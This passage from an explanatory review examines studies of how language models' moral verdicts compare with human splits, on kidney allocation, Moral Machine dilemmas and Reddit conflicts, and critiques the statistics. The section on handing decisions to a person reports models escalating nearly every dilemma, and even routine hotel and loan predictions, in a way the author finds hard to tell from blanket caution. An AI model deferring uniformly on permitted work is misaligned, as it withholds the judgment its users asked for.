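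In the 72 to 28 pair, Patient A would gain five years of life, has no elderly dependents, has waited seven years, could work 20 hours a week and is of normal weight. Patient B would gain ten years, has two elderly dependents, has waited three years, could work 30 hours and is obese. Most people chose A. According to Dickerson and colleagues, people gave more weight than models did to waiting time and obesity, and less to years gained and working hours. In pairs that described criminal records, people were willing to let having children or drinking less make up for serious crimes, but models often did not.

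On several of the divisive pairs, most models preferred the patient most people rejected. A model can be just as decisive when it goes against the majority, so a theory that explains only why models amplify the majority view would not account for these cases.

A model's departure from the majority means less when the majority is narrow. The 53 to 47 split comes from 52 people, and a different sample could easily have tipped it the other way. A model that always picks the same side of that split misstates human opinion about equally badly whichever side it picks. The 72 to 28 pair is better evidence of a real difference in priorities.

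The repeated sessions also help to distinguish disagreement between people from wavering by individuals, which was not possible with the Moral Machine data. Participants in the second study saw each of these pairs up to 20 times, with the patients' positions and the order of attributes shuffled. On the three divisive pairs, they gave their own more common answer 86 to 88 percent of the time. For the 53 to 47 pair, two answers from the same person therefore differed at most 24 percent of the time, while two answers drawn from the whole pool differed about 50 percent of the time. At least half of the disagreement thus came from people holding different views. People wavered most when the weights they gave to the patients' attributes put the two patients close together, and wavering answers took longer.

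These figures bear on the objection that one model should not be compared with many people. On the easy pairs, individuals gave the same answer at least 99 percent of the time, about as consistently as the models do. On the divisive pairs, they gave their less common answer 12 to 14 percent of the time, more than any model did across the 14 pairs of the main test. But those 14 pairs are mostly simpler, and nobody has published how often individuals change their answers on them.

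### Offering a coin flip

The Moral Machine offered only two options, so respondents had to take a side. McElfresh and colleagues gave one group a third button, "Flip a coin". Indecision, meaning here the choice of an option that avoids a verdict, was common. The 62 people in this group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30 percent.

For one pair of patients, 54 of the 60 people who had to choose (90 percent) picked the same one. When people could flip a coin instead, 35 of 62 did, and 22 chose that patient. McElfresh and colleagues report the same pattern for two patients who differ only in whether they have three or four drinks a week. Nearly everyone forced to choose favours the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin. A model that always picks the lighter drinker would closely match the forced choices but not the coin flip that most people prefer.

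The coin also attracted people who had a preference. If the two groups were otherwise alike, those who flipped would have chosen the majority's patient about 71 percent of the time had they been forced to choose, rather than the 50 percent expected from people with no preference. McElfresh and colleagues fitted mathematical models of indecision to the second survey and found that people flipped for different reasons. Some flipped when the patients seemed nearly equal, others when both seemed deserving. Of the 132 people in that survey who could flip a coin, 26 never did so in 40 pairs.

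Dickerson and colleagues added the same option to the 14 pairs. The models rarely chose it, and overall their difference from people was statistically significant. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often of the models, did so far less than people.

Perhaps a coin flip sounds frivolous to a model when a life is at stake. The researchers therefore replaced it with four other options:

- "Both patients deserve the kidney"
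- "Neither patient deserves the kidney"
- "Both patients are too similar"
- "I need more information"

The models seldom chose any of these four wordings either, although the wording did affect how often Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash did. An aversion to coins is therefore unlikely to explain the result. But nobody offered the four wordings to people, so only the coin flip has a human rate for comparison. Few people might say, for example, that neither patient deserves a kidney.

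The models could also be uniformly indecisive. When the researchers removed the conversation history, Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped the coin every time on two pairs that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 did so every time on one. People given such a pair would split between flipping the coin and choosing the lighter drinker. At temperature 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 almost always flipped the coin, but much of their output was gibberish, so this is poor evidence of indecision.

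### Handing the decision to a person

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), a study of automation, seems to show the opposite. It tested when models act on their own judgement and when they escalate the decision to a human. On Moral Machine dilemmas, six models escalated in 68 to 100 percent of cases.

In the first turn of each test, the model read a dilemma and predicted which group the human respondent had chosen to save. In the second, it saw its prediction again and decided whether to implement it or escalate. In some runs it also received a hint about how accurate a simple statistical rule was on dilemmas of that kind. The last column below, based on four everyday tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals, gives the accuracy at which a model would escalate half of the time. A higher value means a more cautious model.

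| Model | Escalated, with hint | Escalated, no hint | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68% | 71% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93% | 91% | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 98% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 95% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | nearly 100% | above 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 94% | above 100% |

Both studies tested Llama 3.3 70B. It hardly ever chose to flip a coin to decide who got a kidney, yet it escalated nearly every car-crash dilemma. The contrast cannot come only from the choice of models, so differences between the set-ups must account for much of it.

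The most important difference is probably that a coin flip decides who gets the kidney, and a patient may die as a result, while escalation leaves the choice to someone with the authority to make it. A model trained to be careful could reasonably avoid the coin flip and prefer to escalate, and people might too if offered both.

The questions also differ. In the kidney study, the model says who should get the organ, and the experimenters don't score its answer as right or wrong. In the escalation study, the model predicts a particular person's choice. The models were right in only 40 to 71 percent of these cases, which is a good reason to escalate even without any moral doubt. The question about doubt also comes in a separate turn, after the model has named a side. In the kidney study, the coin flip is in the same list as the two patients, so a model that leans even slightly towards one patient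 can simply choose that patient.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret the high escalation rates as appropriate uncertainty about dilemmas with no correct answer. That is hard to distinguish from general caution in Llama 3.3 and Mixtral, which also tend to escalate hotel bookings and loans. Qwen3.5-9B's results support this interpretation better, because the model usually acts on its own prediction once its accuracy passes 56 percent, but with a hint it escalated 68 percent of the Moral Machine dilemmas at an accuracy of 61 percent.

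A model that escalates every dilemma gives no more information about which ones are hard than one that escalates none. People who could flip a coin were selective, doing so in 56 percent of answers on one kidney pair and 11 percent on another. Models may be able to express doubt when given a suitable option, but they do so at rates of 98 to 100 percent, which is as uniform as their choices of patients.

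### Training on human choices

If models are too certain by default, training them on human decisions might help. Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, continuing their training on a small, specialised set of examples. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The examples came from McElfresh and colleagues' second survey. The first 30 decisions of each of the 132 people provided 3,960 training examples, and the last ten provided 1,320 test questions. The researchers did this once with the forced choices and once with the answers that included a coin flip.

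| Model | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | With coin, before | With coin, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |

The percentages are the share of human decisions that the model predicted correctly. Before training, the models scored little better on the forced choices than the 50 percent expected from guessing. After training, the best model, Qwen 3, did about as well as a small decision tree trained on the same data (78 percent on the forced choices and 64 percent with the coin). The fine-tuned models also chose lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents about as often as people did.

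A model can become more accurate without exaggerating less. Suppose that people split 80 to 20 on a pair of patients. A model that always chooses the majority's patient predicts 80 percent of their answers correctly, while a model that reproduces the split by choosing that patient at random 80 percent of the time is right in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68 percent, of cases. Accuracy is therefore highest when the model always gives the majority answer, and the gains in the table could come entirely from identifying that answer more often. Testing whether fine-tuning restored the spread would require giving the model the same pair many times and comparing its split with that of many people.

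Before training, none of the four models ever flipped the coin to express indecision. Afterwards, they did so in a substantial share of their answers. But more than 60 percent of their coin flips were on questions where the person had chosen a patient, and they chose a patient in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to express indecision but had not learned when to do so.

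That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers are weaker evidence for it than they appear, because each test pair had only one respondent and people differ in how readily they flip a coin. Suppose that 30 percent of people would flip on every pair, as in the first survey, and that a model flipped at random in 30 percent of its answers. Its rate of indecision would be exactly right, but 70 percent of its flips would be on pairs where the person had made a choice, and it would miss 70 percent of the person's flips. The fine-tuned models may have been somewhat better than chance at flipping on the same pairs as the respondents. Judging them properly would require several respondents per pair.

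The researchers also tested whether models could learn from one person's choices. They showed eight of the nine original models 20 choices by one participant in the prompt and asked them to predict that person's other 20. The examples hardly helped. On forced choices, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 61 to 57 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most, from 58 to 64 percent. Small conventional programs fitted to the same 20 choices reached 77 and 82 percent, so the choices contained a learnable pattern that the models mostly failed to use. Simply showing a model different people's choices therefore does not yet recover the variety of views in a population.

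## Judging everyday conflicts between people

Only a few of the kidney questions divided people closely. Everyday conflicts produce many more divided verdicts, and r/AmItheAsshole, the Reddit forum that van Nuenen and Sachdeva used to test models' consistency, has a large collection of them. Users describe a quarrel with a relative, partner or colleague, and others reply with a verdict and usually a reason. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) compared the split in those verdicts with the split in answers from ten language models.

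### From forum posts to dilemmas

Russo and colleagues collected 22,451 posts from July to December 2024 and their 684,360 direct replies. The forum has five labels: the writer is at fault, the other side is, everyone is, no one is, or more information is needed. The researchers kept the first two and recoded them as "unacceptable" and "acceptable".

Models train on a lot of Reddit text, so they might repeat a post's memorized verdict instead of judging the conflict. To guard against this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini rewrite each post as a neutral story without the forum's phrases. They then asked it three times whether the new text still looked like a forum post, and kept only the 7.2 percent that it never flagged. That left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 verdicts, or about 32 each.

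The rewriting also reduced the models' tendency to side with the narrator. On the original posts, the models matched people well when more than 90 percent of commenters backed the writer, with a KL divergence of 0.12 (a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical). When more than 90 percent blamed the writer, the divergence exceeded 0.35. After rewriting, the divergences were 0.12 and 0.14, respectively.

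The models judged retellings of the posts, whereas people judged the originals. In a check with 100 participants, readers of the two versions agreed 86 to 92 percent of the time on questions such as who the narrator was and what the dispute was about. The check didn't ask for a moral verdict, although van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that a new point of view can change a model's verdict. In one published example, a supervisor writes up her sister, a teenage cashier. The retelling doesn't make clear which sister wrote the post, yet the prompt asks whether "the main actor's behavior" is acceptable.

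GPT-4o mini was also one of the ten models tested, and GPT models matched people most closely. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test the model that had written their variants, because they feared it would favour its own text.

### Agreeing with the majority and missing by 45 points

For each dilemma, let H be the share of human verdicts that say "acceptable" and M the share of a model's answers that do. The model answers as many times as there are human verdicts. The gap is

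Δ = |H − M|.

In one real post, someone asks whether it is wrong not to pay for a brother's graduate school. Suppose that 55 percent of commenters find this acceptable (an invented figure) and that a model says "acceptable" every time. Its gap is |0.55 − 1|, or 0.45. A model that always said "unacceptable" would have a gap of 0.55. Measured by majority agreement, the first model would be right and the second wrong, although both are about equally far from the commenters' nearly even split.

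If 95 percent of commenters had approved, the same two models would have gaps of 0.05 and 0.95. In general, a model that always gives the majority's answer has a gap of 1 − c, where the consensus level c is the share of people who gave the more common answer.

### How much of the gap is arithmetic

At temperature 1, the average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models, about 0.28 for Claude, and 0.31 to 0.34 for DBRX, Llama 3, Mistral Large and Qwen 1.5. Newer models have replaced all of these. A panel that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model had a gap of 0.22. Personas had mixed effects in car dilemmas and did not help here. Prompts that gave the model a typical commenter's age and gender produced gaps of 0.27 to 0.29.

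Russo and colleagues sorted the dilemmas into five bands of consensus, from 0.5–0.6 up to 0.9–1.0, with 323 or 324 dilemmas in each. The first three rows below show roughly what some simple ways of answering would score, calculated by taking the middle of each band as typical.

| Way of answering | Gap in the most divided band | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side every time | 0.45 | 0.25 |
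| Minority side every time | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Each answer half the time | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| GPT models | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Panel of models | about 0.3 | 0.22 |

The GPT models' average gap is no better than that of a responder who splits every dilemma evenly without reading it, and Claude and the open models did worse. The average gap is a poor measure of whether a model understands these conflicts, because a model that always identifies the majority's view can score the same as one that splits every dilemma evenly.

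The paper's main finding is that the gap grows as people become more divided, and arithmetic can account for all of that growth. A responder who always gives the majority's answer would have a gap of 0.05 in the band with the most consensus and 0.45 in the band with the least, without judging the divided dilemmas any worse. The GPT models' gap in the least-consensus band was 0.34, which is below 0.45, so they did not always give the same answer each time they saw a dilemma. They would score 0.34 if they split about 89 to 11 on every dilemma in that band, or if they gave a fixed answer to about 70 percent of them and roughly matched people on the rest.

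In the other four bands, the GPT models average about 0.23, compared with 0.20 for always choosing the majority's side, so they must sometimes have taken the minority's side or wavered where people agreed. The scores at temperature 0, where a model nearly always repeats its answer, give a rough idea of how often the models sided with the minority. GPT-4o mini scored 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.41. If their errors were spread evenly over the bands, GPT-4o mini would have sided with the minority on about 18 percent of dilemmas and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on about 32 percent. The true rates are probably higher, because errors are more likely where people are divided and raise the score less there.

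It is less clear that the models exaggerated the *majority* view on the most divided dilemmas. Russo and colleagues report in a 2025 preprint that the models' fixed answer was usually "acceptable". A model with that habit would give overly uniform answers whichever side most people took.

It is hard to see why five bands of equal width would contain almost exactly the same number of dilemmas, since the only filter described was based on how closely a text resembled the forum. If the bands were actually defined another way, the calculated averages would shift.

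### Newer models and panels

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also found little spread in the verdicts of four models on posts from the same forum, using posts from early 2025 and all five labels. Even the least consistent model, DeepSeek V3, averaged only 0.16 on their scale of variation from 0 to 1. However, they did not compare this variation with how commenters split.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to the gap by consensus level, using questions from outside the forum. The study gave 25 models 2,262 short requests for advice, each with two possible actions. Ten people chose between the actions for each request, and each model answered 20 times at temperature 1. Again the gap was largest where people were most divided. When people split about evenly, a model's more common recommendation made up over 91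 percent of its answers on average. The prompt told models to commit to one action, but it did not require them to choose the same one every time.

These models also went against clear majorities. When 80 to 90 percent of people agreed, the larger models sided with the majority in at most about 85 percent of cases, and small models often did little better than chance. In one case, nine out of ten people thought a manager whose team feared layoffs should hide their own fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it.

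Sauter and Schirmer found similar overconfidence on their dilemmas about breaking moral rules. On a measure of how often answers fall near an even split, people scored 0.6, while the Claude 4.5 and GPT models scored 0.2 at most. The models were overconfident even where their preferences differed from the human consensus, so they were not only amplifying what most people think.

A panel of models can restore the missing disagreement only where its members disagree with one another. In Russo and colleagues' study, the panel scored 0.22, barely better than the 0.23 of its best member, OpenAI's o1, and at temperature 0 both scored 0.29. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one answer from each of ten models from different families and found that, on average, at least 83 percent of the models agreed even where people were evenly divided. If the models had answered by coin flip, the majority would have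 averaged about 62 percent. Someone who asks a second chatbot will therefore usually get the same opinion.

### A narrower range of reasons

People on the forum also give reasons for their verdicts. Russo and colleagues ran the human and model explanations through Value Kaleidoscope, a program that picks out the values a text appeals to, and sorted the resulting 3,783 expressions into 60 values. Five people reviewed the groupings.

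Nine of the ten most common values were the same for models and people, including autonomy, care, respect and honesty, but the models relied more heavily on their top ten. Those ten made up 81.6 percent of all the values the models mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for the human top ten. If all 60 values had come up equally often, any ten would have made up about 17 percent. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of model mentions and 5.5 percent of human ones.

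The models' narrower range of reasons may result partly from their uniform verdicts, because a model that judges an action acceptable every time has no need to give reasons against it. That can't be the whole explanation, since people also gave more varied reasons on dilemmas where nearly everyone agreed. The difference is smaller within single dilemmas, where people averaged 0.57 and models 0.46 on a diversity score from 0 to 1.

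Style may matter too. A model asked for a concise explanation tends to name an abstract value such as autonomy, while a commenter may complain about unwashed dishes, so the program has to infer the value at stake. The human reasons also come from dozens of writers, which would add some variety even if each writer drew on only a few values.

Models can also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that most models closely tracked the label most human annotators chose, but gave weight to different moral considerations when justifying it.

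### Dynamic Moral Profiling

If models answer uniformly because they keep appealing to the same few values, giving them different values might spread their answers out. Russo and colleagues call their method for doing this Dynamic Moral Profiling. It changes only the prompt:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in the human explanations, which gives a set of overall frequencies, G₀.
2. For each topic, such as family or money, draw a version of these frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of generating random sets of proportions. A setting called α controls how close they stay to G₀, and the researchers used α = 10.
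3. For a dilemma with, say, 32 human verdicts, draw 32 profiles from its topic's frequencies. A profile might contain three values, with weights that add up to 1.
4. Put one profile in each prompt, tell the model to judge entirely by those values, and ask for a verdict and a reason.
5. Compare the share of "acceptable" answers with the human share.

The profiles depend only on a dilemma's topic, so they give the model no information about how people voted on that dilemma. Two family disputes receive profiles from the same source even if commenters split 95 to 5 on one and 55 to 45 on the other. To reproduce both splits, the same mix of values has to lead mostly to one verdict in the first case and to conflicting verdicts in the second. This is plausible, since some behaviour looks bad whatever a person values most.

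The average gap fell from 22 points for the panel to 8. Allowing for rounding, the 64.3 percent improvement is this relative reduction in the gap, not the share of verdicts the model newly got right. In the most divided dilemmas, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. The top ten values made up 51.3 percent of mentions, down from 81.6 percent. Profiles built from the six broad categories of moral foundations theory, such as fairness and loyalty, did not improve on the earlier methods, so varying the prompt is not enough alone.

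The size of the gain is less certain. The result depends heavily on α (the average gap was 13.7 points at α = 5 and 11.6 at α = 20), and the researchers appear to have compared the settings on the same dilemmas that produced the headline result. The better estimate of what the method can do comes from 300 new dilemmas, where the gap fell from 24 points to 11.

The 5-point gap on the most divided dilemmas looks too small. A model that answered 32 times at random with exactly the human probabilities would still miss the human share by about 7 points on average, by chance. Either the answers varied less than independent draws would, or the paper omits some detail of the calculation.

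A person who asks for advice once sees none of this spread, so the researchers merged several profiles into one reply. A hundred people each compared merged replies with ordinary ones on five dilemmas. They rated the merged replies as reflecting more perspectives (4.46 against 4.11 on a seven-point scale) and preferred them in 51.6 percent of comparisons. The researchers call this preference significant, but a split of 258 to 242 could easily occur by chance.

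### Whose disagreement the forum records

The comparisons above treat the commenters' split as the human answer. The forum's users read English, are comfortable discussing private quarrels in public, and probably lean towards Western norms, as Russo and colleagues acknowledge. A model that differs from them by 30 points could be closer to another population or even further from it.

The comments are not independent votes either. Users can read and upvote earlier comments, and after 18 hours the forum displays the most upvoted verdict above the thread (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025, *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*). *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,159 people and 135 of the forum's dilemmas, in which some participants were shown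 how commenters had split. Seeing the split raised the share who changed their verdict or became less confident from 5.3 to 15.9 percent, and participants were more likely to do so when more commenters disagreed with them.

That suggests herding, which would make the forum look more united than its users are. But Goglia and colleagues found that later commenters tended to move away from the exact verdict displayed, while still broadly praising or blaming as the majority did. Upvoting could also make the forum look more divided, because people who agree with a popular comment can upvote it instead of writing their own, and Russo and colleagues counted comments, not upvotes. The net effect on the human split is unknown. Correcting for it would probably not make the models accurate on the most divided dilemmas, where always giving the same answer would be far off even if the true split were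 65 to 35.

Russo and colleagues kept only two labels, and it is unclear how many comments this excluded. They report that the two labels cover 98.6 percent of comments, in which case dropping the rest hardly matters. But they also report that the two make up 63 and 27 percent, which leaves 10 percent unexplained, and the preprint and the published paper differ on which label is the 63 percent. One of the dropped labels, "no one is at fault," comes closest to refusing to take sides, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' verdicts were easiest to change on conflicts with that label. Chen and colleagues kept such votes by counting "no one" as clearing the writer and "everyone" as blaming the writer.

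Goglia and colleagues found that about half of the forum's comments contain no verdict. Some of those users may simply want to chat, but others may be undecided, and a split calculated only from verdicts leaves them out.

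## Adding randomness inside the model

Russo and colleagues made models' verdicts more varied by changing the prompt. In *Dropouts in Confidence*, Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025) instead added randomness to the model's internal calculations while it answered. They wanted to know whether making models less confident would bring their verdicts closer to people's.

The researchers tested 32 open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi, Vicuna and Mistral families, using Takemoto's wording. They used 10,000 dilemmas that mix the attributes to compute each model's nine AMCEs and its distance from humans. To measure confidence, they used a second set of 9,000 dilemmas, with 1,000 for each attribute in isolation.

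### Reading off the probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each one it computes a score for every token that could come next. For the second set of dilemmas, Kwon and colleagues started the model's answer with the word "Case", so that the next token would be "1" or "2". If the scores for these two tokens are l₁ and l₂, the probability of "1" is

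p₁ = exp(l₁) / (exp(l₁) + exp(l₂)),

and the probability of "2" is 1 − p₁. Ignoring all other tokens loses little, because these two held 98.4 percent of the probability on average.

This gives the model's spread on a single dilemma at temperature 1 without asking it many times.

However, the answers used to calculate the distances came from ordinary sampling, whose settings can make answers more uniform than the model's underlying probabilities. The 18 Llama and Qwen models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a "top-p" of 0.9, a rule that keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach 90 percent. If the software applies the temperature first, as is usual, any label with an original probability above about 79 percent comes out every time, so a model that favors one label 80 to 20 always gives that label. Some of the uniformity that dropout was meant to reduce may therefore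 come from the sampling settings, and the paper does not compare dropout with relaxing them.

### Entropy and mutual information

The measure of uncertainty is binary entropy. For a label with probability p it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when the model is certain of either label, 1 when p is 0.5, and 0.47 when p is 0.9 or 0.1. Three further quantities apply it to a whole set of dilemmas:

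- Total entropy is the binary entropy of the average p across the dilemmas.
- Conditional entropy is the average of the binary entropies of the single dilemmas.
- Mutual information is total entropy minus conditional entropy. It measures how much knowing the dilemma helps to predict the label.

Two dilemmas are enough to show the difference. The second and third columns give an invented model's probability of answering "1".

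| Model's state | Dilemma A | Dilemma B | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly sure of opposite labels | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Undecided on both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Fairly sure of the same label | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

In the first row, the labels average to an even split, although the model gives one label a fairly high probability each time. Only conditional entropy reflects spread.

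All of these quantities describe labels, so they reflect preferences only indirectly. If the younger group survives under Case 1 in half of the age dilemmas, a model that always spares the young has a conditional entropy of 0 and mutual information of 1. A model that spares them with a probability of 74.5 percent in every dilemma, matching the human share, has a conditional entropy of 0.82 and mutual information of 0.18. So a method that made an overconfident model's choices vary about as much as humans' do should raise conditional entropy and, unless the model also strongly favored one label, lower mutual information.

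### Dropout while the model answers

A language model processes each token by drawing on the tokens before it in proportion to a set of attention weights. Dropout sets each weight to zero with probability r and, in its standard form, scales up the rest to compensate. Kwon and colleagues used rates of 0.05 and 0.10. At 0.10, one layer might lose the link between the word "death" and the people who die while other layers keep it, and another run would lose different links. Unlike temperature, which only changes how the model samples from its finished scores, dropout changes the scores themselves.

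Engineers introduced dropout to keep networks from memorising their training data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed that it could also estimate a trained network's uncertainty, by leaving dropout on, running the same input several times and measuring how much the output varies. As *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes it, this method starts from a network trained with dropout. Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout in training, and Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, found that models trained without it did better on several language tasks. Many of the 32 models were therefore probably trained without dropout, so the variation it causes may not show which dilemmas are hard for them.

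### Results

Dropout brought most models closer to people. The table gives some of the distances, with the average of all 32 in the last row.

| Model | No dropout | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.686 | 0.631 | 0.522 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 1.066 |
| Phi-4 | 0.989 | 0.946 | 0.790 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.170 | 1.262 | 1.291 |
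| Gemma 2 27B | 1.419 | 1.405 | 1.419 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.796 | 1.733 | 1.335 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.808 | 1.663 | 1.300 |
| Average | 1.302 | 1.265 | 1.157 |

At a rate of 0.05, the distance fell for 26 models and rose for six. At 0.10, it fell for 24, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. The lower rate had little effect, since 22 of its 32 changes were smaller than 0.05, and with 10,000 dilemmas a change of a few hundredths could be due to chance. At the higher rate, the distance fell by more than 0.3 for six models, all small ones whose preferences had started far from people's.

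The effect persisted when the labels changed from "Case 1/2" to "Option A/B", but its size varied. For Llama 3.2 3B, the improvement shrank from 0.28 to 0.11. For Qwen2.5-3B, the text reports a rise from 0.29 to 0.53, but the paper's main results give the first figure as 0.50. If 0.50 is correct, the labels made almost no difference for that model.

On the 9,000 isolated dilemmas, total entropy and mutual information rose with dropout, while conditional entropy hardly changed. The statistical tests treat 288 combinations of model and attribute as separate observations, although they come from only 32 models, so the p-values (below one in a hundred million) overstate the certainty. The pattern fits poorly with the paper's explanation that dropout works by reducing overconfidence, because nearly unchanged conditional entropy means the models were on average about as sure of each single answer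 as before.

Even without dropout, the models' confidence did not track how much people disagreed. Gemma models were mostly very confident and Llama models less so, whatever the attribute. People favour the larger group in 75.5 percent of decisions and staying on course in only 53 percent, yet most models were about equally confident on both.

### The check with three annotators

Kwon and colleagues also compared Qwen3-1.7B, the model with the largest gain, to new human judgments. Three annotators answered 100 questions without knowing which version of the model had produced which answers. The mean squared error between the model and the average human choice fell from 0.369 to 0.263 with dropout.

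Three people are too few to show how a population divides on a dilemma, and the check covers only the model that had improved most. Dropout reduced this model's error on the three annotators' choices, but the error is still so high that answering 50 percent to every question would have done at least as well. With choices coded as 0 and 1, that strategy would give an error of at most 0.25, because no human average is more than 0.5 away from its answer.

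### What random swaps do to an AMCE

Much of the improvement could come from noise alone. Suppose that a disturbance swaps each of a model's answers with probability τ, whatever the dilemma. A share p for one side becomes p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)τ, and the AMCE, 2p − 1, becomes

(1 − 2τ)(2p − 1).

In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) derive the same factor for human respondents who sometimes pick the option they do not prefer. Every AMCE shrinks towards zero by the same proportion, and none changes sign if τ is below one half.

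For example, GPT-4o, which was not among the 32 models, had AMCEs of 0.9 for species and 0.2 for age, against 0.58 and 0.49 for people. Swapping 15 percent of its answers at random would bring them to 0.63 and 0.14. Its distance from people over these two attributes would fall from 0.43 to 0.35, because the gain on species outweighs the loss on age. The model would look more human even though its age preference, which was already too weak, would become weaker.

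Kwon and colleagues report such losses, warning that dropout "does not guarantee a better alignment with human preferences" and that alignment on age and species can get worse. Their example is Llama 3.1 70B, which improved overall. In the 52-model study, the Llama models of that size were already close to people on species, so shrinking that preference would soon move them away from human preferences.

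Adding any amount of uniform noise must bring a model closer to people if it starts further from them than a coin-flipper, whatever its preferences are. As τ goes from 0 to one half, the model's distance from people goes from its starting value to the coin-flipper's, which is 1.07 to 1.17 depending on the human value for number. The squared distance follows a curve that bends upward, so between those two ends it lies below the straight line that joins them.

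Of the 32 models, 22 started further from human preferences than random choice would be. At a rate of 0.10, 15 of those 22 moved closer. These included all ten models that started at a distance above 1.5, which moved closer by 0.31 on average, though none got below 1.16. The average distance for all 32 models ended at 1.157, about the same as for random choice. The weaker models therefore improved mostly by becoming more like random choice.

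The better models were already closer to people than a coin flip would be, and they moved closer still. Noise can also cause this by shrinking preferences that are too strong overall. For shrinking alone to move Llama 3.1 70B from 0.703 to 0.550, its nine AMCEs, taken together, would have to be about a quarter larger than the human ones. That is possible, but the paper shows these AMCEs only in a chart, without giving the numbers.

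### Human answers contain noise too

The same formula suggests that response errors distort the human baseline. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight conjoint surveys from political science, asking each person one question twice, at most a few minutes apart. On average, people chose the same option only 77 percent of the time. At 75 percent, the formula implies that about 15 percent of answers do not reflect the respondent's preference, which would shrink every AMCE to about 0.7 of its true size.

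If Moral Machine users were that unreliable, their underlying preference for species would be about 0.82 rather than the measured 0.58, and some of the models' apparent exaggeration would only reflect fewer slips. GPT-4's value of more than 0.9 would still be higher. The correction is probably too large for the Moral Machine, though nobody has measured it there. The surveys asked people to compare long tables of attributes, and simpler survey questions gave more repeatable answers. Participants in the kidney studies also repeated their choices 86 to 88 percent of the time, even on pairs that divided people.

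### Signs of something besides noise

Of the 22 models that started further away than a coin flip, six moved even further away, which uniform noise could not cause. Five of these increases were 0.05 or less and may be due to chance. The sixth, 0.12 for Llama 3.2 1B, is less likely to be.

Qwen3-8B is a clearer exception. Without dropout it tended to save the smaller group, but at a dropout rate of 0.10 it shifted to saving the larger one. Random swaps could have weakened the original preference but not reversed it. Kwon and colleagues also report that the model's biases on fitness, gender and social status became smaller, which noise would explain.

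They put most weight on mutual information. Models whose mutual information rose more tended to move closer to people, while changes in total and conditional entropy had no significant relation to the distance. If the label did come to depend more on the dilemma, the models were using the text better and not just answering more randomly.

But random flips can also raise measured mutual information. A model that answers "1" with a probability of 0.9 in every dilemma has a mutual information of 0. If dropout changes this probability to 0.1 in a randomly chosen fifth of the dilemmas, each answer is as confident as before, and conditional entropy stays at 0.47. But the average probability of "1" drops to 0.74, total entropy rises to 0.83, and mutual information rises to 0.36, although the answers still contain no information about the dilemmas. The results show the same pattern. The calculation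 is misleading because it counts every difference in probability between dilemmas as a response to their content. Averaging many dropout runs of the same dilemma before computing the entropies would avoid the problem, but the paper mentions no such step.

Another possible explanation is that dropout weakened the label habit, which can create false preferences on dilemmas like Takemoto's. Total entropy and mutual information would then rise, and a real preference for saving more people, previously hidden by the false one, could appear. This would fit both the Qwen3-8B and the entropy results. Running the test on dilemmas with balanced labels would show whether this explanation is right.

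### Noise in the wrong places

Suppose that people split 95 to 5 on one dilemma and 55 to 45 on another, and that a model always takes the majority side. Swapping 15 percent of its answers on each dilemma gives it a split of 85 to 15 on both. Its average gap from people falls from 25 points to 20 because its answers are less extreme. But its gap on the first dilemma doubles from 5 points to 10, and its answers still don't reflect that people disagree more on the second dilemma than on the first.

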